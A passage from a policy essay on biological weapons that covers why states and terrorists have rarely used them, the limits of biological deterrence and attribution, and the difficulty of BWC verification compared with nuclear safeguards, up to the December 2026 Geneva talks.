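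The workshop summary is inconsistent about why attacks are so rare. The panel on terrorism thought that making a usable weapon would remain too difficult for individuals and small groups, even with AI. In its main findings, however, the summary describes the technical barriers as seemingly low and says there is "no good explanation" for the near-absence of attacks. Better AI tools could lead to more attacks if lack of skill has been holding people back, but they should change little if hardly anyone has wanted to attack. In that case, safety depends on motives that outsiders understand poorly.

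### Why states have mostly stayed away

States have the money and staff that small groups lack. Cross and Carus count about two dozen states that have had a biological weapons programme since 1900, with the number peaking at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. The Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of staff, was highly unusual. In April 2025 the American government reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran retained an interest in developing one, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. Even if all four are counted, the total is well below the peak of ten.

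Cross and Carus use this history to argue against what they call technological determinism, the belief that states will build a weapon because science has made it possible. Biology has advanced greatly since the 1970s, while the number of known weapons programmes has fallen. They think the main reason is that biological weapons have little use in war, and that governments readily accept a ban on weapons they do not want. A contagious agent is especially unattractive because it could infect the attacker's own population, as COVID-19 made obvious. They consider assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock more likely than a deliberate pandemic.

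This is a strong objection to predictions of a biological arms race, but it depends on a count of detected programmes. Cross and Carus themselves point out that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme and that small programmes look almost exactly like civilian research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably still have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The workshop participants thought North Korea would probably use biological weapons against South Korea in a large war.

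Their account of how programmes began also allows science a larger role than their conclusion does. Influential scientists persuaded several governments to start programmes, often with only a vague idea of their military purpose. New discoveries could give a future adviser something to promote, even if they do not make a programme inevitable.

A state can also cause an epidemic by accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax does not spread between people, so only those who had breathed in the spores died. A similar leak of a contagious agent could have spread to other countries.

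### Policies designed for a few states

If ability and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people both able and willing to start a pandemic is the number who are able multiplied by the share of people who are willing. Suppose one person in ten million would do it if they could. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about one in 10,000. If a million people have it, the chance is nearly one in ten. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the rarity of willing people offers less protection as more people gain the ability.

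Ability and willingness are probably related. Years of scientific training give teachers and colleagues time to notice a dangerous person, and give that person time to find another purpose. This doesn't always work, since the Justice Department's suspect in the anthrax letters was a senior army scientist. But if AI made the training unnecessary, it would remove this safeguard as well as a technical barrier.

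Nuclear policy can concentrate on a few governments, each of which controls its own weapons and can sign an agreement about them. Similar agreements are still worth having for biology, because states remain best able to build a large weapons programme. The BWC also requires each member to prohibit biological weapons on its territory, so in principle it reaches private groups. But a government still has to find those groups, and Anthropic could not establish what its users intended even after reading their messages. This is one reason to control things that many attackers would need, such as made-to-order DNA or the most capable AI models, because such controls don't depend on identifying the attacker first.

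Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents involve no hostile intent, so there is nobody to threaten or persuade. The workshop participants expected both risks to grow as people move further into wildlife habitats and more laboratories acquire powerful tools. Any country with wildlife, farms or a microbiology laboratory could be the source. Many of these countries have never had a weapons programme, and arms control negotiators have had little reason to think about them.

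## Does nuclear deterrence carry over to biology?

A government might want biological weapons to deter attacks, just as nuclear powers keep missiles. Separately, it might want to deter biological attacks against it, whether or not it has biological weapons itself. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but it still tries to deter biological attacks by threatening other kinds of retaliation and preparing to limit the harm.

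### The attacker's calculation

Both questions depend on how a possible attacker weighs gains against costs. Suppose an attack has a chance s of succeeding and would be worth G to the attacker if it did. The victim has a chance a of working out who was responsible and, if it does, a chance r of retaliating, at a cost C to the attacker. The attack looks worthwhile if

s × G > a × r × C

Deterrence by punishment makes the right-hand side larger, and deterrence by denial makes the left-hand side smaller.

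After a nuclear missile attack, the victim would know almost at once who had launched it, so a, the chance of identifying the attacker, is close to 1. If enough of the victim's own missiles survive, r, the chance of retaliation, is high too, and C, the harm retaliation would do, could be the loss of the attacker's cities. If the victim of a biological attack had only a 30% chance of identifying the attacker and would then retaliate only half the time, the expected punishment would fall to 15% of C. The threat would need to be nearly seven times as severe to have the same effect, and nobody can make a nuclear threat meaningfully that much more severe.

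These numbers are invented, and in practice they would be the attacker's guesses. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, points out that the adversary decides whether deterrence succeeds, based on what it expects to gain and lose. A defender with excellent vaccines or missiles can still fail to deter someone who doesn't know about them.

### Can a biological weapon deter as a nuclear one does?

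Koblentz wrote in 2004 that a strategic deterrent must allow the victim of a surprise attack to strike back and inflict unacceptable damage. Nuclear weapons can do this because they are hugely destructive and reliable, face no effective defence and can survive a first strike. Their owners can also display them.

The political scientist Susan Martin had argued two years earlier that biological weapons could play the same role. She thought they would let even small states protect their vital interests and keep major powers from intervening. She expected their effect on world politics to be even greater than that of nuclear weapons because they are easier to acquire.

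Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, made a related proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015. He wanted a deterrent that could not cause a nuclear winter, and suggested non-contagious biological weapons as one of two replacements for nuclear arms. He reasoned that they could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Two specialists, Furmanski and Koblentz (2015), replied in the same publication that such weapons would not deter reliably (*The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*).

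Both doubted that the damage would be certain enough to deter an attack. Physicists have measured the blast, heat and radiation of nuclear weapons in hundreds of tests. Nobody can measure what a biological weapon would do to a city without experimenting on people, and the results would vary with the weather and the surroundings. Furmanski adds that filters in modern buildings would remove much of the agent and that polluted air can kill it. He also distrusts the high casualty estimates from the Cold War, because the people who produced them depended on them for their budgets and careers. Apart from the Chemical Corps, which sponsored the weapons, no branch of the American armed forces showed much enthusiasm for biological weapons.

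The uncertainty is worse for a retaliating country. An aggressor can wait for good conditions, but a country that has just been attacked may have to respond at once, whatever the conditions. Biological weapons therefore suit a first strike better than retaliation, whereas a stable deterrent needs weapons that suit retaliation better.

Defences make the damage even less certain. An opponent can vaccinate people beforehand or treat them during the incubation period. Koblentz argues that these defences can weaken a biological deterrent even if they aren't always ready. Their existence may be enough to make the deterrent's owner doubt that retaliation would work.

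This argument shows that a biological weapon is a worse deterrent than a nuclear one, but not that it has no deterrent effect. A government might hesitate to attack a country that had a one in five chance of killing a million people in return. In 1993 an office advising the US Congress estimated that a single anthrax attack could cause up to 3 million casualties under the right conditions. Koblentz himself allows that biological weapons might deter an opponent from using the same kind of weapon, or add to a country's general ability to deter.

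### A deterrent that has to stay secret

The need for secrecy is a more serious problem for Baum's proposal. The superpowers could display their missiles during the Cold War because seeing a missile did not help the other side stop it. A country that revealed which pathogen it had prepared would tell its opponent which vaccine to make. It would also admit to breaching the BWC, unless it had first left the treaty.

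Koblentz gives two examples of deterrents that failed because the countries they were meant to deter did not know about them. North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and reacted forcefully. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads in reserve. The missiles' commanders had authority to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States learned of this only in 1995, so the reserve could not have influenced their decisions during the war.

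Few governments have advertised their biological weapons. Cross and Carus found only two, the United States and Egypt, that publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they still had it. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 Livermore workshop also noted that states with biological weapons almost never acknowledge or demonstrate them as a deterrent.

A hidden biological arsenal might survive a first strike because the enemy wouldn't know where to attack. But a defector can suddenly end that protection by revealing where the weapons are, and can also reveal how to defend against them. Senior officials from the Soviet programme defected in 1989 and 1992, and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected in 1995. A nuclear submarine, by contrast, is still hard to find after its existence becomes public. Large biological programmes have also tended to rely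 on factories that could produce weapons in wartime, instead of keeping big stockpiles, and a country that needs weeks to make its weapons can't threaten immediate retaliation.

### A disease can spread back to the attacker

Baum excluded contagious agents because they could start a pandemic. Such agents would avoid part of the reliability problem, since a small release can grow. But if R is also 3 in the attacker's country and nobody responds, 94% of its own unprotected population would eventually catch the disease too. Allies and neutral countries would also suffer.

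A threat to retaliate with a contagious biological weapon is hard to believe, because the government making it could not control the resulting epidemic, which would endanger the people the threat was supposed to protect. Nuclear retaliation can also harm the country that carries it out, through fallout or nuclear winter, but a government can choose how many nuclear weapons to use and where.

Blowback, the danger that a disease will spread back to the attacker, discourages an attack even if the victim would never identify the attacker, because the disease itself would harm the attacker. The Belfer Center considers blowback a significant deterrent for any pathogen that spreads between people, but warns that this deterrent would weaken if AI helped designers make biological weapons more controllable.

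The risk of blowback has not stopped every state from building contagious weapons. The Soviet Union weaponised smallpox on an industrial scale, even though the virus could have spread back across its borders. Its leaders may have trusted their vaccines, or they may have meant to use the weapon only in a war that had already destroyed much of the country. Blowback would also do little to deter an apocalyptic group that wants everyone to die.

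### Why the United States renounced biological weapons

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, after a review he called the first thorough one "ever undertaken" at presidential level. He recalled that the subject had been almost taboo during his eight years on the National Security Council under President Eisenhower.

The government publicly justified giving up biological weapons largely by saying that their effects were unpredictable and uncontrollable and that they had little military use. Koblentz, citing later histories, adds a reason closer to the one Meselson had been urging. Officials had concluded that biological weapons were powerful and easy enough to acquire that other countries might copy the American program. The United States could already deter a biological attack with its nuclear and conventional forces, so it would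 gain little by keeping biological weapons and might encourage their spread.

The renunciation is good evidence that a nuclear power can do without a biological deterrent. Britain and France also abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones. The renunciation is much weaker evidence about a country with no nuclear weapons, which might still prefer an unreliable deterrent to none.

The American decision to give up biological weapons did not persuade the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme soon afterwards, violating the BWC, which it had helped to negotiate. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that even the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins despite the order to give them up.

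Experts disagree about how many other countries had biological weapons programmes. Koblentz cited an official count of countries suspected of developing biological weapons, which rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002. That is higher than the peak in Cross and Carus's count, but some of the suspected countries may not have had programmes. Neither count can show how many governments would have started a programme if the United States had kept its own.

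### Finding out who did it

A victim can't punish an attacker it can't identify. The Soviet Union blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and the scientific study that traced it to a military plant appeared in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The FBI took seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001, and he died before prosecutors charged him. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute after more than six years. Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and Koblentz notes that these attempts came to light only when its leaders stood trial years later.

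To trace an outbreak, investigators need early samples of the pathogen, a good record of how it appeared and spread, and reference material for comparison. Doctors need the same scarce samples to develop tests and treatments. The Belfer Center also worries about the quality of American outbreak records. In 2025 the federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, much of which paid for laboratory testing and outbreak monitoring. States have challenged the cuts in court, but in many cases the money has not been restored.

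Genetic analysis may shorten the investigation if someone has engineered the pathogen. Laboratories have habits, such as preferring certain DNA components or joining fragments in a particular way, and software can learn to recognise these habits. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of a set of engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that geneticists use as tools.

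However, the software can recognise only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and most of those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are missing. The Belfer Center estimates that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data, under strict access controls. It is also unclear whether AI will eventually help attackers hide such traces. An attack with a natural strain might show no sign of engineering. Even a correct match to a laboratory would not show who had taken the pathogen or why.

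Blaming the wrong party for a biological attack could be worse than failing to identify the attacker. In the 1960s, strategists worried that a third country might attack one superpower and make the other look responsible, a danger they called "catalytic war". Radar and satellites that could track bombers and missiles reduced this fear. As Koblentz observed in 2004, no comparable warning system exists for disease. A terrorist group could in principle attack American forces in the Middle East and leave evidence pointing to a hostile government.

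Better attribution should still deter some attackers, since it raises *a* in the calculation above. The effect depends on how well attackers believe attribution works. If a government lets potential attackers know that its investigators have successfully traced pathogens in exercises, they may hesitate even if the methods would not work every time.

### Threatening nuclear retaliation

The United States has renounced biological weapons, so it can't respond to a biological attack in kind. It has sometimes hinted at a nuclear response instead. Before the Gulf War in 1991, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq of terrible consequences if it used chemical or biological weapons. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the response might be nuclear, although President George H. W. Bush had already decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

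Iraq used neither kind of weapon against the American-led coalition, so the bluff may have worked. However, Iraq's secret orders reserved some of its missiles for use in case of a nuclear attack on Baghdad or a loss of contact with the leadership. Iraq may have been saving them to protect the regime, regardless of what Baker said. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, so the war never fully tested either side's threat.

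A threat of nuclear retaliation is most believable if an attack has killed a great many people and everyone knows which government ordered it. A biological attack may meet neither condition. If the harm is small, nuclear retaliation would be grossly disproportionate. If the harm is large but investigators are only 90% sure who was responsible, retaliation would have a one in ten chance of killing a huge number of people in an innocent country. Retaliating for what later proved to be a natural outbreak would be an even worse mistake.

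The political scientist Scott Sagan identified another danger in 2000, which he called the "commitment trap". A president who has threatened nuclear retaliation may feel forced to carry it out to protect the country's reputation, even when it would be a terrible choice. The threat may make a biological attack less likely, but it makes nuclear war more likely if the attack happens anyway. It also implies that nuclear weapons are useful against non-nuclear dangers, which makes it harder for the government to persuade countries without them not to build any.

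The United States has only partly settled whether it would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use them against non-nuclear states that kept their commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even after a biological attack. It reserved the right to change this promise if the biological threat grew. The Belfer Center says only that the threat of nuclear retaliation "may or may not be credible".

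Threats of sanctions, criminal charges or conventional strikes are usually more believable than threats of nuclear retaliation. A government can act on them with less certainty about who was responsible, and it can partly reverse some of them if the evidence changes. But these penalties also hurt the attacker less, so deterring an attack with them requires a higher chance of identifying the attacker.

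### Attackers who don't fear punishment

The threat of retaliation would not deter some attackers, even if they expected it to be carried out. A terrorist group may have no territory to bomb, and some extremists might welcome a violent response as part of a final battle between good and evil. Koblentz thinks a state could also be hard to deter, and cites Japan, whose leaders accepted war with a much stronger country when they attacked the United States in December 1941.

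A government that thinks it can neither deter an attack nor defend against it may be tempted to strike first. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which officials suspected of helping al-Qaeda make chemical weapons. Some members of the administration had doubts about the intelligence and the legality of the attack. Koblentz describes how the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what the administration would say if it left the factory standing and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. The evidence against the factory has been disputed ever since. The same mistake would be easy to make with biology, because a vaccine factory contains much of the equipment a weapons programme needs.

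### Making an attack futile

Deterrence by denial doesn't require the defender to know who might attack. If better defences reduce an attacker's chance of success from 80% to 20%, the expected gain from attacking falls by three quarters, even if nobody would identify the attacker. This is a large advantage over deterrence by punishment when there may be thousands of possible attackers.

For a contagious agent, the best result is to keep R below 1. Each case then leads to fewer than one more on average, and an outbreak that starts with N₀ infections causes a total of about

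N₀ / (1 − R)

In the earlier example, masks and cleaner air reduced R from 3 to 1.1. If health workers prevented 30% of the remaining transmission by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, R would fall to 0.77, and 100 initial infections would lead to only about 435 in total. An attacker who hoped to start a pandemic would have much less reason to try.

Surveillance helps because a response can begin only once somebody notices the outbreak. Regular waste water testing, for example, can detect a pathogen without waiting for enough people to become ill and visit a doctor. Surveillance also makes a surprise attack harder and, unlike missile defence, rarely alarms a rival.

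A defence can only deter attackers who know about it, but publicising it can cause problems. Announcing a smallpox vaccine stockpile discourages smallpox attacks, but it may encourage an attacker to choose something else. Governments can advertise air filters and good surveillance more freely, because these work against many pathogens.

Deterrence by denial is also weaker against someone who wants only to cause fear. The anthrax letters killed five people and still disrupted the American government and postal service. A defence that kept an outbreak to 435 cases would be a public health success, but the outbreak might still give a terrorist the publicity they wanted. An attacker might also target a country with poorer defences, and a contagious disease could then spread from there to the defended country.

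### Recent American proposals

The United States "lacks a holistic [biological weapons] deterrence strategy", according to *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study by INSS, the research institute of the National Defense University. The study drew on interviews and on two workshops in the winter and spring of 2025. DTRA, the Pentagon agency that funded it, describes a three-part plan: preparing for attacks and limiting their effects, keeping pathogens and expertise away from adversaries, and identifying attackers and holding them to account.

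Diane DiEuliis, one of the study's co-authors, wrote *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (2026) with Giordano. They argue that the defence department should not rely on denial alone, because most denial measures take effect only after an attack. Detectors can miss a new agent, and a countermeasure takes time to develop, manufacture and distribute. Meanwhile people fall ill, and the armed forces may be unable to fight. DiEuliis and Giordano also think that so many people are gaining the skills to mount an attack that defences cannot cover every threat.

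They want to add "disruption", which means interfering with weapons programmes, and "diminishment", which means gradually reducing an adversary's capacity to run them. Their suggestions include export controls, sanctions, visa restrictions and cyber operations. They acknowledge that such measures could drive programmes further into hiding or hold back useful research.

Their point about delay is sound, as the time it took to vaccinate people against COVID-19 shows. But much of what they propose is closer to prevention than to deterrence. Seizing a laboratory's equipment stops an attack even if no one there has changed their mind. It could also discourage others from starting a programme, but the government has to know whom to target, and denial is attractive because that is difficult to know.

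At the launch of the study in March 2026, the defence official Robert Kadlec said the goal was to ensure that the United States was never vulnerable to "biological blackmail" (DVIDS, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). Such blackmail would face the same problem as a biological deterrent, because the blackmailer would have to prove that the weapon existed without helping the victim prepare for it. The danger is more realistic for a country that could not make a vaccine or distribute drugs in time even after a warning.

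In August 2026 the Belfer Center proposed a strategy it calls "deterrence by resilience". The strategy would combine prevention, surveillance, attribution, fast countermeasures and quick recovery to make adversaries doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or bring them a strategic advantage. The center presents this as a new approach because it considers deterrence by denial and by punishment "increasingly insufficient".

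Much of the plan is deterrence by denial under another name, since it mainly aims to persuade an attacker that an attack would achieve little. Its emphasis on recovery does add something, because an attacker who wanted to cripple an economy for years would gain less if hospitals, factories and schools could reopen within weeks. The plan would be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody, because the same preparations would limit the harm from any outbreak.

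It is less certain how much the plan would deter attackers. The Belfer Center itself thinks that biology favours the attacker. If that remains true, a capable state might still expect to do great damage to a resilient country. The plan's success would also be hard to measure, because a year without attacks could mean either that the defences discouraged an attacker or that nobody was planning an attack.

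### Accidents and natural outbreaks

Deterrence cannot prevent natural outbreaks, because nobody chooses to start them. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that 1.7 million undiscovered viruses circulate in mammals and birds.

Laboratory accidents are slightly different, because people do choose how careful to be. In 2004, two researchers at a Chinese disease control institute in Beijing caught SARS, and an outbreak followed. In 2014, mistakes at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and the agency also shipped a sample contaminated with a dangerous strain of bird flu. Fines and inspections can encourage laboratories to take more care. A threat of military retaliation would add very little, since nobody at either institution wanted a release.

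Threats can even make accidents more dangerous, because a government that expects punishment for an outbreak from one of its laboratories has a strong reason to hide it. The Belfer Center blames China's delayed reporting of COVID-19 on a system whose economic and political incentives favour silence. In a fast epidemic, a few weeks' delay in reporting could cause more deaths than the threat of punishment prevents. Countries may therefore need to treat a promptly reported accident much more leniently than a deliberate release, although a government could exploit this by claiming that its attack was an accident.

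Nuclear deterrence also can't prevent a war started by a faulty warning system. Nuclear powers can reduce that danger by changing how they handle their own weapons, but no government controls all the places where a pandemic might begin.

### Why have biological weapons hardly ever killed anyone?

Biological attacks are rare, which puzzled the Livermore workshop. Deterrence may already be working, but there are other explanations. Apart from Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War, the known cases of biological warfare have been small and mostly ineffective. Some covert attacks may have gone unnoticed, since a death from a disease or toxin can look natural. Cross and Carus say the Rhodesian and South African governments used biological agents against guerrillas, and that such use usually escaped detection. People would notice an attack on the scale of a pandemic, but they might mistake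 it for a natural pandemic.

Cross and Carus think biological weapons have rarely been used mainly because they are not very useful. Their argument is somewhat circular, because part of their evidence is the rare use they are trying to explain. The small size of most programmes is better evidence. Koblentz considers the weapons more useful. He points out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all developed them for attacks behind enemy lines, along with military doctrines for using them. Cross and Carus reply that evidence of a Soviet doctrine is very thin.

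Other scholars credit a taboo, a shared belief that using disease as a weapon is wrong. Governments kept their programmes secret, which suggests they at least feared being caught. The Soviet programme was classified more highly than the country's nuclear weapons. But chemical weapons have also been widely condemned, and their use has been banned since 1925, and Italy, Japan, Egypt and Iraq all used them in war after that. Chemical weapons work within minutes or hours, which makes them more useful on a battlefield than biological weapons, so the contrast supports Cross and Carus. They add that the number of known biological programmes has not risen even though the norm against them has come under more pressure. This is weaker evidence, because a new secret programme might take years to discover.

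Technical difficulty probably explains much of the restraint among terrorists and small states, but it can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never used biological weapons in war. They are the only countries known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale.

Those two countries had good reason to fear each other's nuclear weapons, so deterrence may have mattered there. Japan's use of biological weapons against China, which could not respond in kind, also fits this explanation. The European side of the Second World War shows the risk of reading too much into such cases. Britain and the United States prepared biological weapons to retaliate against a German attack, and no attack came. But Hitler had explicitly forbidden offensive biological work, and the Allies had greatly overestimated the German programme, so they could easily have credited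 their threat with stopping an attack that Germany was not planning.

Different reasons may have restrained different actors, and each could fail in its own way.

| Source of restraint | What could weaken it |
|---|---|
| The weapons have little use | Designers learn to make them more predictable or controllable |
| Using them is taboo | Governments come to believe that others are ignoring the ban |
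| They are hard to make | AI and automated laboratories replace scarce skills |
| Attackers fear retaliation | Attackers become confident that nobody will identify them |

False accusations can damage the taboo even if nobody breaks the ban. Russia has accused the United States of running secret biological weapons programmes for more than a decade, and some of the Livermore participants thought that such claims by Russia and China were weakening the taboo. So far, Cross and Carus have found no country that started its own programme in response.

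## Can pathogens and knowledge be controlled as uranium and bomb designs are?

The aim of arms control is to prevent weapons from existing, so that nobody has to deter their use. Governments have done this for nuclear weapons mainly by tracking uranium and plutonium, and less by keeping bomb designs secret. A pathogen is much harder to track because it multiplies, and most knowledge about pathogens is already public because doctors and vaccine makers need it.

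### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and reports what enters, leaves or changes form. Each plant keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Usually about once a year the operator takes stock, and inspectors check the result by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and analysing samples. They then calculate

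material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should now hold 520. If inspectors find 519.5, the missing half kilogram could easily be measurement error. If they find 510, the operator has to account for the missing 10 kilograms.

The IAEA judges whether a gap matters using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. This last material would need further enrichment before anyone could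 use it in a bomb. The values allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that could explode.

Accounts of nuclear material are never exact. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore checks the inventory more often at such plants, and also uses cameras and seals that reveal tampering.

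Good accounts also omit material that a state never declared. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors checked only its declared material. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Inspectors can swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, which does not occur in nature. Chyba thinks this stronger system can work reasonably well because a secret programme has to produce its fissile material on an industrial scale unless it steals it.

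The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that they covered only particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers. Safeguards are a way of stopping new countries from building bombs, and they do not limit existing arsenals.

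### Why a material balance fails for a pathogen

Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in good conditions. At that rate, one cell becomes about a billion in ten hours. If someone removed a trace of a culture on Monday, the laboratory could have as much as before on Tuesday. The closing stock would match the accounts, so the loss would not show up as material unaccounted for.

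The equation needs reliable figures for additions and removals. These are hard to get for microbes, which multiply wherever they have food and warmth, and laboratories routinely kill cultures they have finished with. Plutonium also increases inside a reactor, but physicists can calculate by how much from the reactor's fuel and power. A laboratory can still count its tubes, as American rules require for the most dangerous pathogens, and might notice if one went missing. But the count would not show that someone had taken a drop from a tube.

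Biology has no useful equivalent of the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb could be made. A contagious agent can cause an epidemic after only a few infections. A large anthrax attack would take far more material, but the amount in a laboratory's freezer is a poor guide to how much someone could grow from it later.

Inspectors also learn less from swabs at biological sites than at nuclear ones. A particle of highly enriched uranium shows that someone has enriched uranium, but anthrax spores could come from a weapons programme, a vaccine laboratory or infected cattle.

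The smallpox virus is the closest biological equivalent to plutonium, since it no longer occurs in nature and only two laboratories officially hold it. Even so, in 2014 workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s. Chyba adds that scientists have rebuilt viruses from their genetic sequences, so destroying every sample of a virus would not necessarily prevent someone from recreating it.

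Locks, guards and fewer collections still make theft harder, but no amount of bookkeeping can assure other countries that nothing has gone missing.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

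Chyba and Greninger describe the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme as "on a continental scale". Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments had suspicions, especially after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979, but learned how large the programme was only when scientists defected.

Mutual visits began shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1991 Soviet experts toured former American weapons sites. One was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who had believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. He said the visit changed his mind, and he defected the following year. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely over access to Russian military laboratories. Chyba and Greninger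 wrote in 2004 that some former Soviet facilities were still closed to outsiders.

Iraq had signed the BWC but not ratified it when it began producing anthrax and other agents. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors far stronger powers than any arms control treaty provides. Iraq admitted only to a small amount of defensive research.

The inspectors eventually disproved this with something close to a material balance. They could not count bacteria, so they counted growth media, the nutrients used to culture them. Import records showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted filling weapons with them only after the head of its weapons programmes defected in August.

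The same accounts later misled people. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991 but could not prove it, so the missing growth media seemed to point to a hidden stockpile. The United States used such gaps in its case for war in 2003, and after the invasion its own investigators found no biological weapons. A gap in the records can result from hidden weapons or bad record-keeping, and its size does not show which.

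### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi violations led BWC members to negotiate an addition to the treaty, called a protocol, that would have created a system for checking compliance. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received visits from international staff, and accepted investigations when another member accused them of cheating.

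The talks lasted six years. In March 1998 the draft published by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998), which negotiated the protocol, still had the section on voluntary visits in square brackets, meaning diplomats had not agreed on the wording. The chairman proposed a compromise text in 2001, but in July the George W. Bush administration rejected it and withdrew from the negotiations. An American official later called the treaty "inherently unverifiable".

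The American government argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because they could hide weapons work inside legitimate laboratories or move it to undeclared sites. It also feared that visits would expose secrets about its biodefence programme and its biotechnology companies, which were the world's largest. Some countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and the United States opposed this too.

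Supporters, including most of America's European allies, had never expected certainty. They thought declarations and visits would make cheating more expensive and risky, and that inspectors would gradually learn what normal activity in each country looked like. They also hoped to give innocent countries a way to answer false accusations.

The American objection to inspections was strongest for small laboratories, where a visit that finds no violation proves very little, and weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one. The United States also had more secrets to protect than most members, so it could reasonably worry more than its allies about what inspections would expose, but that did not make it right about their benefits.

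### The talks in 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2021 the United States proposed a working group to consider measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to a 2022 conference report from CBW Events, which covers meetings on biological and chemical weapons. Members set up such a group in 2022. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system, but he gave no details of how it would work.

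BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed setting up another group to develop specific measures. The working group would not create an inspectorate itself, but the new group would consider inspections, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate suspected violations, and whether the treaty needs its own agency. It would report by the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft also proposed increasing the treaty's permanent staff from four people to seven, compared with about 2,500 at the IAEA.

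Members spent much of 2026 on the wording. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed on about 60% of the text at the start of the February session and 75% by the end. They still disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. By late August the share was 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Both figures include wording that diplomats had accepted only informally, and none of it counts unless they accept the whole report.

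On 21 August the Netherlands presented a compromise on what the new group would discuss, and all members accepted it. According to an automated United Nations transcript, it covers prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. The wording follows the first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, but quantities would be hard to verify because living agents multiply.

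The BWC Working Group works by consensus, so a single country can block it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, although the United States also questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Export controls were another obstacle. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insisted on their right to refuse risky exports.

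The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the members to agree that week and pointed out that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. The path towards verification was still under discussion, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (Hürriyet Daily News). The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference had warned in August that failure could put the members back where they were in 2021.

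### How much could inspectors verify?

Nobody can prove that a country has no biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors can't prove that a country has no nuclear weapons either, because their measurements have errors and a state may have secret sites. It is more useful to ask whether verification would make a programme likely enough to be discovered that a government would hesitate to start it.

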